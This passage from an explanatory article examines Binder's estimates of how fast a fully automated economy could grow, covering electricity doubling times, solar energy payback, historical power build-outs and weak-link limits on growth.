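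Fuel could slow growth more than metals would. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building a second economy of the present size would use up most of the remaining affordable oil. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the maximum rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.58. Copper mines would need about 40% more capital per tonne by the time the economy had doubled, but mining is too small a part of industry for that to matter much.

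A fully electric economy without fossil fuels would also grow more slowly, because solar farms, batteries and reactors need more capital than gas plants for the same output. At projected 2030 costs, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, so output would double in about a year and a half. At 2023 costs, the solar figure is 0.37, a doubling time of nearly two years. Four hours of storage can't make solar power reliable, as Binder agreed in reply to a reader, and a larger battery would lower the rate further. Part 4 of his series covers how fast the solar industry could replicate its own factories.

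### Production methods for cheap labour

Binder expects a robot economy to grow considerably faster once it drops methods designed around human workers. He considers several changes that need no new inventions. His starting point, with lags treated in more detail, is a maximum growth rate of 0.68. Removing offices, canteens and payroll departments, which robots do not use, raises it to 0.88.

The next change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows by 2% a year. When output doubles every year, the economy outgrows the machine early in its working life, and the steel would have been more useful in two flimsier machines. Industries could also go back to using more labour and less machinery. Together with better management of average factories, these changes bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41, a doubling time of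 about six months.

Older production methods would also allow faster growth. American industry had a higher maximum growth rate in 1947 than it does now, because companies have since replaced many workers with machines. A steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment was expensive to run at human wages, but it would be cheap to run with inexpensive robots. Binder had a program choose the best method for each of 97 comparable products from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Together with most of the other changes, this gave growth rates of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. His overall range of 1 to 2 a year means a doubling every four to eight months.

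These numbers are less certain than the one-year estimate. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied the limits on how far companies could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support them. Binder also extrapolates from small historical changes in wages to a fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour. Older methods that need less machinery can burn more fuel, and he has not recalculated fuel depletion for the new mix. Lags also limit the gain. With a six-month lag, doubling A in the formula from 0.79 to 1.58 raises actual growth only from 0.59 to 0.97.

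### Why electricity doubles last

The economy can grow at its maximum rate only once it makes the right mix of goods, and today it makes mostly consumer goods and services. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest path from the current US economy to that mix. He groups industry into 71 sectors, keeps consumption at today's level, and treats the output of utilities (electricity, gas and water) as the best single measure of the economy's size.

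With factories staffed around the clock and no construction lags, utilities take 2.4 years to double their output, 1.4 years to double it again and 1.1 years for the third doubling. At today's working hours, the three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months in both cases.

The two-industry economy shows why electricity is so much slower. Suppose power plants still make $10 of electricity a year and contain $80 of steel, but households use $9 of the electricity. The mills have only $10 of capital and make $10 of steel a year, of which $6.60 is left after repairs. If a planner sent all the remaining steel to power plants from the first day, the electricity supply would take about 15 years to double.

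The planner can double electricity output much faster by expanding the mills first, with just enough new power plants to run them. After 3.8 years the mills make five times as much steel. All the steel not needed for repairs can then go into power plants, which finish the doubling in another 1.2 years. The whole process takes five years, a third of the time the direct route would take. The next doubling takes about 2.6 years because the mills already exist.

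Three features of the real economy produce the same pattern. First, electricity is already a large industry, so doubling it requires a lot of new output, while the machinery industry is small enough to double with a modest share of the country's resources. Second, producing a dollar of electricity takes far more capital than producing a dollar of machinery. Third, the industries that make that capital have to grow before they can supply it.

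This also explains why longer working hours help so much. Construction equipment runs about 40 hours a week, so staffing sites around the clock lets the planner build far more without waiting for new machines. Existing power plants can also produce more, since the American utility sector runs at about 73% of capacity on average. Part of the first doubling therefore probably needs more fuel but hardly any new construction.

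Even a small group of investors could start the process. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that they build an automated industry alongside the ordinary economy. If they invested 13% of national income in it, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1%, doubling would take about twelve years. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the automated industry reinvests its own output.

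### What lags and saving do to the first doubling

The table shows how many years utilities take to double their electricity output once, and then a second time, with factories staffed around the clock. The lag applies to both buildings and equipment.

| Largest share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
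| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic, so he estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years and the second about half as long. Raising the reinvested share above 70% would barely speed up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb more. Americans now invest only about 18% of national income, and at 20% the first doubling would take almost six years even without lags.

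The lag assumption deserves the closest scrutiny. Raising the lag from zero to half a year adds 1.5 to 1.7 years to the first doubling, while cutting reinvestment from 50% to 30% adds only 0.9 to 1.2 years. If crews built at the speed of today's American gas projects, the lag for power plants would be at least a year, and the first doubling would take about six years or longer.

Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would not help much. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but they are using most of it, and a factory could not use most of the rest. Binder finds that recycling would save at most a few months, even if the materials lost none of their value.

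### Is four to five years plausible?

China roughly doubled its electricity output with human workers between 2002 and 2007, from about 1,650 TWh to 3,280 TWh. That supports the first doubling in Binder's model, which is only a little faster. But China could draw on a huge pool of migrant workers and buy equipment from abroad, and the United States now produces more than twice as much electricity as China did in 2002. An automated economy would not need migrant workers, but it would first have to build tens of millions of robots. In Binder's model, the number of robots reaches 20 million in about four years.

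Doubling the American supply would mean adding about 500 GW of average output. With gas plants, that would take about 850 GW of capacity, or around 13 years of the world's present turbine production. With solar farms, it would take about 2,000 GW of panels, which the world's factories could make in two years, and 8,000 GWh of batteries, which they could make in three. But most of those factories are in China, and Binder's model holds foreign trade at today's level, so it leaves out the extra panels that idle Chinese factories could make. A country free to buy those panels might finish its first doubling sooner than he calculates.

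The figure also covers the whole economy's electricity supply, of which data centres used about 1.7% worldwide in 2025. Their share of the supply could therefore double in absolute terms if total supply grew by only 1.7% and nobody else used the increase. In Binder's model, most new electricity goes to factories, mines and building sites because that makes the economy grow fastest, but an AI company with different priorities could outbid them.

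### One planner, and automation on the first day

Binder's calculation assumes a single planner who knows every industry's needs in advance. Over a long enough period, the best plan is nearly the same whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes, because the fastest way to get either is to build up the fast-growing industries first and switch to the desired product at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip will likewise go out of the way to use a motorway.

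Real companies don't coordinate like the planner in the model. Binder expects prices to coordinate them instead, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers and owners reopen idle factories. But turbine prices have risen steeply, and manufacturers still plan to double output only every seven years because they remember the last collapse in demand. The model leaves out this fear that demand will disappear after a new foundry opens.

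The model also assumes full automation from the first day. Some tasks may take years longer to automate, which would slow growth. Binder points out a bias in the other direction. By the time robots could do everything, companies would probably have spent years moving towards automated production, so the economy would start closer to the mix it needed.

Binder's model also leaves out time for permits. Its first doubling takes about four years, but American power projects that recently began operating had taken a median of 4.8 years just from applying for a grid connection. Governments would have to abandon or transform most of the approval process to make the modelled pace possible.

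Vasco Grilo, reposting a podcast interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair description of a maximum growth rate, which is how fast an economy could grow if its owners wanted only growth. The transition estimates account for lags and limits on saving, so they are more useful for forecasting than the one-year figure.

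### Queues for equipment

In his more detailed work on lags, Binder counts three months for a large transformer, which is how long the factory takes to make one. He leaves out the years that buyers now wait for turbines and transformers. These queues form when customers order more than factories can produce, and the model already limits every industry to what its factories can make, so adding the queues to the lag would count the same shortage twice.

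The sectors are so broad, though, that the model can miss a shortage within one of them. With 71 sectors, gas turbines are grouped with pumps and machine tools, and the planner can expand "machinery" as though any factory in the sector could make any of its products. The sector doubles within months in the model, but a new foundry for turbine blades takes two to four years, and robots would not shorten the trial runs that show whether its blades will last. To grow quickly, an automated economy would probably build fewer large gas turbines and more of whatever its existing factories could produce quickly.

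## How fast could a solar power system copy itself?

Solar panels are an obvious thing for an automated economy to build, because idle factories could already make hundreds of gigawatts more of them. But making panels takes energy, and a solar industry that ran on its own electricity could grow no faster than its panels could generate the energy used to make them. In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses this constraint to look for a physical limit on growth. His earlier estimates used only production methods that companies have run at scale, while this one also assumes decades of engineering progress. His results therefore combine full automation with better energy technology and do not apply to AI that only plans.

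### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose some solar farms produce E units of electricity a year and have a payback time of T years. Adding one unit to their yearly output then takes T units of electricity. If output grows at a rate g, the owners add gE to it each year, which takes gE × T. They can't use more than the farms produce, so gET can't exceed E, and therefore

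g ≤ 1/T

Binder puts the energy payback time of American solar farms at about 1.6 years if all industry runs on electricity. Farms with an average output of 1 GW therefore take nearly 14 TWh to build. If all their output went into building more farms, leaving none for data centres, they could grow at a continuous rate of 0.64 a year and double every 13 months. If data centres took half the output, the farms would double every 26 months.

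The world's solar capacity grew by about 27% a year between 2014 and 2024, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. At an energy payback time of 1.6 years, building the new farms took more than a third as much energy as the existing ones produced. If energy had been the only limit, solar power could have grown more than twice as fast.

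### Energy cannibalism

Physicists worried about this limit well before anyone applied it to AI. Pearce (2008), *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, describes a "cannibalistic effect" in which a fast-growing nuclear industry uses up its own output to build more reactors. He treats all the world's reactors as one plant and arrives at the same formula. If the energy payback time is five years and the industry grows by 20% a year, it supplies no net energy.

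Pearce asked whether reactors could replace most fossil fuels by 2050 while energy demand kept rising. Nuclear capacity would have had to grow from 349 GW to about 18,850 GW in 40 years, or 10.5% a year. With an energy payback time of ten years, which was within the range of published estimates, the industry could not grow faster than 10% a year without outside energy. The reactors would have saved no emissions until the expansion slowed.

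Ten years is too long for a modern reactor. Pearce took the figure from a 1985 study whose American estimates, for one grade of uranium ore, ran from 5.5 to 92 years. The United States then enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which by his numbers uses 24 to 75 times as much electricity as centrifuges. It closed its last diffusion plant in 2013. Pearce also counts the energy for dismantling the reactor and storing its waste, which does not limit growth now because owners will use it decades later. The formula works for any energy source if T includes only the energy that builders need before the plant starts.

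### What today's panels and power plants take to build

Fraunhofer ISE estimates that a solar power system made in Europe takes about 1.1 years in northern Europe, and 0.9 years in the south, to generate as much energy as was used to make it. This is partly because manufacturers use less silicon, about 2 grams per watt of panel capacity in 2024 compared with 16 grams in 2004. According to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), the environmental impact of making panels has fallen markedly since the inventory's 2020 edition. Factories now cut thinner wafers, lose less silicon in sawing and melt down more of their own scrap.

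Binder's 1.6 years is longer mainly because most studies count a panel's output as the fuel that an ordinary power plant would have burned to produce the same electricity, which is two to three times as much energy. That makes sense when the panels replace coal, but a solar economy that runs only on its own output has no fuel to save, and it must use electricity in place of the gas that now heats glass furnaces. Binder's figure is therefore better for estimating a growth limit, though his economic data are from 2017 and manufacturers have improved since.

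The figures in his table assume the conditions of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, in which robots work around the clock and factories have no offices or canteens.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Growth limit a year | Payback with solar power and electric industry | Growth limit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
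| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

Today's American power industry, which still relies mostly on fossil fuels, appears to take 30 days to generate the energy used to build it. Published studies put the figure for most power sources at around a year. Binder writes that the two sets of numbers broadly match, which is true for solar farms but not for fossil-fired plants.

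The likely explanation is in the mathematical appendix. Binder's payback time for an industry counts only that industry's own product. For the power industry, he adds up the electricity that all the suppliers use to build more power plants, but not the coal burned in steel mills or the diesel burned in trucks. A gas plant takes little electricity to build because most of the energy used to make its steel and concrete comes from burning fuel. Other studies count that fuel as well. When Binder replaces the fuel with electricity and the gas plants with solar farms, his calculation counts all the energy, and the payback time rises to 1.6 years.

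So the 30-day figure is not evidence that gas plants could copy themselves every month. Each industry's limit is only a ceiling, and the whole economy can grow far more slowly than any of these ceilings. But with solar power, the power industry's ceiling of 0.64 is close to the whole economy's 0.48, so the solar farms slow its growth.

Cheaper energy would have a limited effect on growth in today's economy. Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel mills would then limit growth.

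### A solar panel that lasts one year

A normal solar panel weighs more than 10 kg per square metre, mostly glass, because it has to survive 25 years of hail and wind. A fast-growing economy does better with cheap equipment that wears out sooner, so Binder designs every component to last one year and uses as little material as he can.

His panel is a plastic film about as thick as a human hair and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it over the ground and staple it down, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over a field. The film contains two layers of perovskite, the light-absorbing material in the newer solar cells described earlier. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs infrared. Engineers call this pair a tandem cell.

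A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A panel there turns 25% of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre of panel takes about 4.1 megajoules (MJ), or 1.1 kilowatt-hours, and the panel generates that much energy in 28 hours.

Supplying steady power to a city 1,000 km away takes much more than a panel.

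| Component | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and the long power line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The panels account for 1.8 days of the payback time here because the batteries and the line lose some of the electricity, so the system needs more panels. The electrical equipment accounts for the largest share, especially the aluminium in the line. A data centre beside the panels would not need the line, so the payback time would fall to 4.3 days.

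The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain. Binder sizes them only to last the night. Like any off-grid solar farm, the system would need many more panels or a backup to get through a cloudy week.

Better chemistry could shorten the energy payback time by a factor of about three at most. Removing the oxygen from an ore takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the process. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. If manufacturers reached the minimum for every material, Binder's system would have an energy payback time of 3.4 days.

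### From a 10-day payback to a 16-day doubling

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could grow at a continuous rate of 35 per year, doubling about every week. Two other factors would slow this growth.

One factor is the delay between when factories use energy and when the panels they make start producing it. Molten aluminium spends about a day in the smelter, copper takes about a week to refine, and panels that robots finish installing at dusk produce nothing until sunrise. The average delay, weighted by the energy involved, is 2.4 days.

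The other is the energy that goes into the factories. A smelter normally spreads this over decades of output. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, so each tonne of metal has to carry a much larger share. Binder's example is a single aluminium smelting pot that takes 2.6 terajoules (millions of MJ) to build. The metal it makes in a year represents about 62 terajoules, so the pot needs 16 days to handle as much energy as its builders used. He repeats the exercise for 36 production steps and gets

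g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 is the payback time without factories, and 154g is what the factories add. The second term grows with g because faster growth means younger factories. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, and at that rate the factories raise the payback time to almost 19 days.

| What the calculation includes | Growth limit a year | Doubling time |
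|---|---|---|
| Energy for the solar system only | 35 | 7 days |
| Also delays in making and installing it | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy for the system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| System, factories and delays | 16 | 16 days |
| System and factories as energy-intensive as today's, without delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

Binder assumes that each factory stands next to the one it supplies. Up to twelve days of transport between each step and the next would lengthen the doubling time of his slowest design to about a month.

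The factories' construction times deserve more suspicion. Claude estimated them at two to three weeks for most factories and up to five for the hottest furnaces, while Tesla took 168 days to build its Shanghai plant. But the doubling time is not very sensitive to construction times, because factories in Binder's design take little energy to build compared with the energy in the products they make. If every factory took six months to build, the same calculation would give a doubling time of about 33 days, and two years would give about 80 days. With today's heavier factories and two-year construction times, a rough version of the calculation gives about four months.

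These limits come from energy alone. The calculation assumes that robots, lorries and power chips are available whenever needed. Binder thinks such complicated machines could limit the speed of copying more than energy does, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

Davidson and Hadshar expect that physical labour will eventually double in days or weeks, and Binder's figures support the slower end of that range. Microscopic machines would not do much better if they stored electricity overnight and sent it across a country, because they would need batteries and conductors made of the same elements. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if they used the power where they collected it. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they do not generate or transmit electricity.

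### How much depends on technology that does not exist at scale?

Silicon still holds about 98% of the solar market, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Tandem cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder expects 22% to 25% from full-sized panels. Nobody has shown that a film of these cells would survive a year outdoors without glass.

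Lower panel efficiency would slow copying only slightly. If the panels produced half as much electricity, the system would need twice as many, and the payback time would rise from 10.4 to 12.2 days. Without delays, the doubling time would rise from 13 to 14 days. Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into the line and the converters, which would not change.

A short panel life would be tolerable while the system was growing. If the system doubled every 16 days and panels lasted three months, factories would be making about fifty times as many panels as needed replacing. Durability would matter more once growth stopped. If everything in the system lasted three months, making replacements would then use about 12% of its electricity, compared with 3% if everything lasted a year.

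Replacing perovskite with silicon makes a much larger difference. At Binder's sunny site, after losses, each watt of steady power requires about 9 watts of panel capacity, which contain about 19 grams of silicon at 2 grams per watt. Purifying silicon and growing crystals from it takes very roughly 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so making the silicon in those panels takes almost 80 days of the system's output. The payback time rises to about 88 days and the doubling time to at least two months. Allowing for the silicon factories would probably raise the doubling time to more than three months.

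The perovskite film therefore determines whether the doubling time is a few weeks or a few months. The silicon version would still double several times faster than today's solar farms, because it leaves out the glass, aluminium frames and steel that panels need to last 25 years. But silicon wafers are brittle and would need some stiffening, which would add back part of that weight.

The batteries carry a smaller risk. They depend on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year (8,760 hours). Replacing it with simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from about 55% to 50%, so the system would need slightly more panels.

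### Earlier designs for self-copying machines

In 1980, long before robots could run such a factory, a NASA summer study proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would mine the soil and build a copy of itself in about a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares it with other designs. Freitas, who co-edited the study's report, wanted the project to cost a tiny fraction of national income and use rockets that would exist within two or three decades.

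The main concern in the study was closure. NSS's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the National Space Society's posted text of the report, defines closure as whether the factory can supply itself with every material, part and assembly technique it uses. The engineers proposed to find the gaps, add machines to fill them and check again, because each added machine needs parts of its own.

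Even a small share of imported parts can limit exponential growth. If the lunar factory made 95% of its own mass and imported the rest, each copy would need 5 tonnes from Earth. Ten doublings would produce 1,023 copies and require more than 5,000 tonnes of imports, so the factory could keep doubling only if the deliveries doubled too. A solar industry that bought its power chips from someone else would have the same problem.

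In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed something similar for deserts on Earth. They wanted to fight global warming by turning carbon dioxide into rock, but the machinery would have been unaffordable, so they decided it would have to build itself, according to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*. Their machines, which they called auxons, would be 10 to 30 cm long and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up topsoil and carry it to electric ovens, which would separate it into iron, aluminium, silicon and other common elements at up to 2,300°C. Others would shape these into new machines and solar panels.

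Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. By the formula above, doubling in three months requires a payback time under about four months, and doubling in six requires one under about nine. Both limits are shorter than the payback time of today's silicon systems. They used only common elements partly to keep the payback time short, since extracting rare ones would mean heating far more soil than the machines needed.

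Lackner and Wendt did not show that the colony could make everything it used. Freitas and Merkle point out that the paper does not say what the auxons, furnaces and sensors would consist of, or how the colony would make chips. Lackner and Wendt themselves worried that hot hydrogen would leak from the ovens and could explode in air.

Freitas and Merkle argue that larger self-copying machines tend to take longer to copy themselves, and fit a curve in which the time rises with the fourth root of the mass. The fit is loose, since scaling up from the 100-tonne lunar factory would predict about a year and a half for a 443-tonne space probe that Freitas designed, but the probe would take almost 54 years. All these machines exist only on paper, so the curve reflects designers' assumptions more than what is possible.

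### Land, minerals and heat

A system that doubled every 16 days would soon be limited by the size of the planet. The world's electricity supply now averages about 3.3 terawatts (TW; one TW is 1,000 GW). The table starts from that figure and uses Binder's estimates of the materials in his design.

| Limit | Average power at which it binds | Doublings from today's supply | Time at 16 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
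| Known caesium reserves | 60 TW | 4.2 | 67 days |
| Known iodine reserves | 70 TW | 4.4 | 71 days |
| Known tin reserves | 480 TW | 7.2 | 115 days |
| Known copper reserves | 1,100 TW | 8.4 | 134 days |
| All the land on Earth | 6,000 TW | 10.8 | 174 days |

Data centres drew 55 GW in 2025, and they could use a thousand times as much before these limits mattered, as long as other users did not take the materials first.

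Supplying the world's energy use from all sources, roughly 18 TW, would take 450,000 square kilometres at 40 watts per square metre, about the area of Sweden. Losses in batteries and long transmission lines could increase that area by half. Panels over the entire Sahara would produce about 360 TW. Beyond a few hundred terawatts, panels would have to cover farmland and forests, so land would probably become the practical limit before tin or copper.

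The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, but Binder thinks that engineers could find a recipe without caesium and extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Mining capacity would limit growth much earlier than reserves would. The world produces only about 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, enough for roughly 330 GW of his panels, so doubling today's electricity supply would take ten years of iodine production at the present rate. Iodine producers would have to expand as fast as the rest of the supply chain. Because the panels last a year, their owners would also have to recover almost all the iodine from the old ones.

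Binder's numbers suggest that copper would run out when panels covered less than a third of the land, although he writes that it would become scarce only after they covered most of it. At 1,000 TW the system needs 884 million tonnes of copper. Known reserves are 980 million tonnes, and all identified resources are 1,500 million, which would run out at about 1,700 TW. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that aluminium windings make motors and transformers about 30% larger.

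The last limit is heat, because all the energy from a nuclear or fossil-fired plant ends up warming its surroundings, and the Earth can lose the extra heat only by getting warmer. Pearce cites a calculation that human energy use in 2000 warmed the planet by about 0.008°C and would have to grow 130-fold, to around 1,600 TW, to cause 1°C of warming. That model appears to leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Based on the warming climate scientists expect from carbon dioxide, 1°C would take closer to 650 TW of heat. Since a reactor releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, nuclear power would reach that point at about 200 TW of electricity.

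Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but Pearce notes that dark panels on bright deserts are an exception. Sand reflects perhaps 35% to 40% of sunlight, while a panel reflects 5% to 10%. A square metre of Binder's film on sand would absorb about 60 watts more than the bare ground while delivering 40 watts of electricity. Per unit of electricity, that is half the heat a reactor releases. Covering the whole Sahara would warm the planet by something like 0.8°C, so a solar industry that large would also cause a climate problem.

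## What could hold growth below the modelled rates?

In Binder's model of a fully automated American economy, electricity output doubles in four to five years and then again in about half that time. A few countries have come close to the speed of the first doubling with human workers, but none has then doubled its output again in less time.

### The fastest build-outs on record

In March 1974, after the oil crisis, the French government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear reactors. A single state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered the reactors from a single manufacturer in a few standard sizes. Between 1980 and 1985, nuclear output rose from 61 TWh to 224 TWh, and its share of French electricity rose from 24% to 65%.

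The American gas boom started and ended more quickly. Developers raised gas capacity from about 220 GW in 2000 to 355 GW in 2003, but electricity generation from gas rose by only about 8%, because gas became more expensive and demand was weak.

China added a record 311 GW of solar capacity in 2025, according to Mercom India's *Strong Solar Buildout Pushes China’s Power Capacity to 3,890 GW* (2026). That brought its solar total to 1,200 GW, 35% more than a year earlier (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 5 February 2026*, 2026).

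| Build-out | Growth of the new source | Its doubling time | Doubling time of the country's whole electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear output, 1980–85 | 61 to 224 TWh | 2.7 years | 12 years |
| American gas capacity, 2000–03 | 220 to 355 GW | 4.3 years | About 100 years |
| Chinese solar capacity, 2025 | Up 35% | 2.3 years | About 14 years |

Binder's estimate covers the whole supply, so it should be compared with the last column. Growth in that column is much slower because French reactors mostly replaced oil and coal plants, and many of the new American gas plants stood idle. Growth in capacity can also overstate growth in supply. China's total generating capacity grew 17.3% in the year to October 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end* (2025), a rate that would double it in a little over four years. But its electricity output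 grew only about 5% in 2025, partly because solar panels have a low capacity factor.

None of these countries was trying to double its electricity supply, so the table shows what they needed more than what they could have built. France's new reactors raised its annual output by about 33 TWh each year, an eighth of the country's 1980 supply. At that pace, France could have doubled its 1980 supply in eight years, more than half the speed of Binder's first doubling. China did double its output in five years, from 2002 to 2007, when its new factories needed the power.

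The second doublings fit the model much less well. China's took about ten years, and French nuclear output took twenty years to double again after 1985. Binder expects the second doubling to take half as long as the first because the factories that make the equipment will already exist. France and China also had those factories, but demand no longer grew fast enough to keep them fully used.

### Why wind and solar growth levels off

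In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell described a twentieth-century pattern in which a new energy source grew about tenfold per decade, doubling every three years, until it supplied roughly 1% of the world's energy. After that it grew by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage.

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, found the same slowdown in individual countries. Where growth had stopped accelerating, it had typically peaked at 0.8% of the country's total electricity supply a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. At a constant rate like this, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A country that gets 3% of its electricity from solar and adds 0.6 points a year would double its solar share in five years and double it again in another ten. Adding as much electricity as the country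 already uses would take about 170 years at that rate.

The researchers also expected wind and solar to grow faster in countries that started later, since panels and turbines had become cheaper and better, but they found no such effect. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* attributes this to the late starters' less favourable politics and economies, which cancelled out the benefit. This counts against the idea that AI could speed up construction simply by making power plants cheaper.

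The same article reports that solar growth in large countries rarely exceeded 1.1% of supply a year. China has since far exceeded that rate. If its new panels average 13% of their maximum output, which is typical there, the panels it added in 2025 will produce about 350 TWh a year, more than 3% of the country's electricity. So the article's limit depended on the countries and years in the sample.

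China added 86 GW of solar between January and July 2026, 61% less than in the same months of 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV Installations Recover To 14.08 GW In July 2026* (2026). Solar capacity at the end of July was about 16% higher than a year earlier, a rate that would double it in almost five years. China still had the factories and crews, but new pricing rules had made solar farms less profitable.

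This stop-and-start growth is common. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, find that national wind and solar growth usually stops accelerating at about 3% of electricity generation. It then averages about 0.7 percentage points a year, with bursts and lulls. The same group projects in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* that solar will supply about 12% of the world's electricity in 2030 and only 21% in 2050. From data up to 2015, their method projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, reasonably close to the actual 7%. But global solar growth was still accelerating when they made their projections, so the date of the slowdown is uncertain.

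### Would the same limits apply to robots?

These projections assume that whatever slowed energy growth in the past will do so again. An automated economy would remove some of those limits, though it would still need land and permission to build. Weak demand would matter less because the economy would use far more electricity, and robots could relieve shortages of workers.

A level of 3% is too low for a country to have run out of uses for solar power, and most countries could have trained more installers. Subsidies, grid connections and local politics are more likely reasons for the slowdown. Jakhmola and colleagues list conflicts over land, local opposition and political backlash among the barriers that grow as countries build more. Robots would not directly remove any of these barriers.

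The record is a good guide to growth if AI plans the projects and people build them, because the same kinds of crews, landowners and officials would be involved. It is little help in estimating how fast machines could build a plant in an automated industry, but it is still the best evidence on how long governments and the public tolerate rapid construction.

### The slowest necessary task

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow growth. One slow task can hold back everything else. Suppose AI designs 100 power plants a year, but electricians can wire only ten. Only ten plants can open, and another hundred designs would not change that. Many economists call a task like wiring a weak link.

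The size of the effect depends on how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the scarcest task sets output on its own. At one or above, enough of one task could eventually make up for any shortage of the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3. If AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

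(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs that those tasks account for today. Jones and Tonetti apply this to all the mental work in the American economy, which they put at a third of national income. Unlimited mental work would raise output by only about 18%. The result is sensitive to σ: a value of 0.5 gives 50%, and 0.75 more than triples output.

If AI can only do planning, and mental work makes up 10% of the cost of a power plant, unlimited free planning would let the same crews and machines build less than 5% more plants. This estimate probably understates the benefit where crews are ready to start but are waiting for paperwork.

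If people always had to do 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti expect growth eventually to slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that could stay human for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. Binder replies that a shortage of carers or babysitters does not limit how much steel and electricity an economy can make. That answers the first two examples, but a shortage of electricians would slow the construction of power plants.

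### If one task in 20 stays human

Binder also responds to the objection that physical production could be held back by essential tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move to those tasks. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti's equations contain the same effect, because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. Suppose people do 100 equally demanding tasks and machines take over 95 of them in unlimited quantities. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold if none of the displaced workers move to the last five tasks, and about 72-fold if they all do. The equations give Binder's figure of 20 when σ is zero, so that figure is cautious, provided that the displaced workers can move.

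Binder's 20-fold gain also requires that people keep one in 20 of the tasks they do now, rather than one in 20 of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate, with ChatGPT's help, that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. If people went from doing 19% of all tasks to 5%, each remaining task would get only about four times as many workers.

Workers who lose office jobs to AI would also need time to retrain for work such as wiring substations. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts about as long as Binder's first doubling. AI instruction through a headset might shorten the training, but licensing rules would have to change too.

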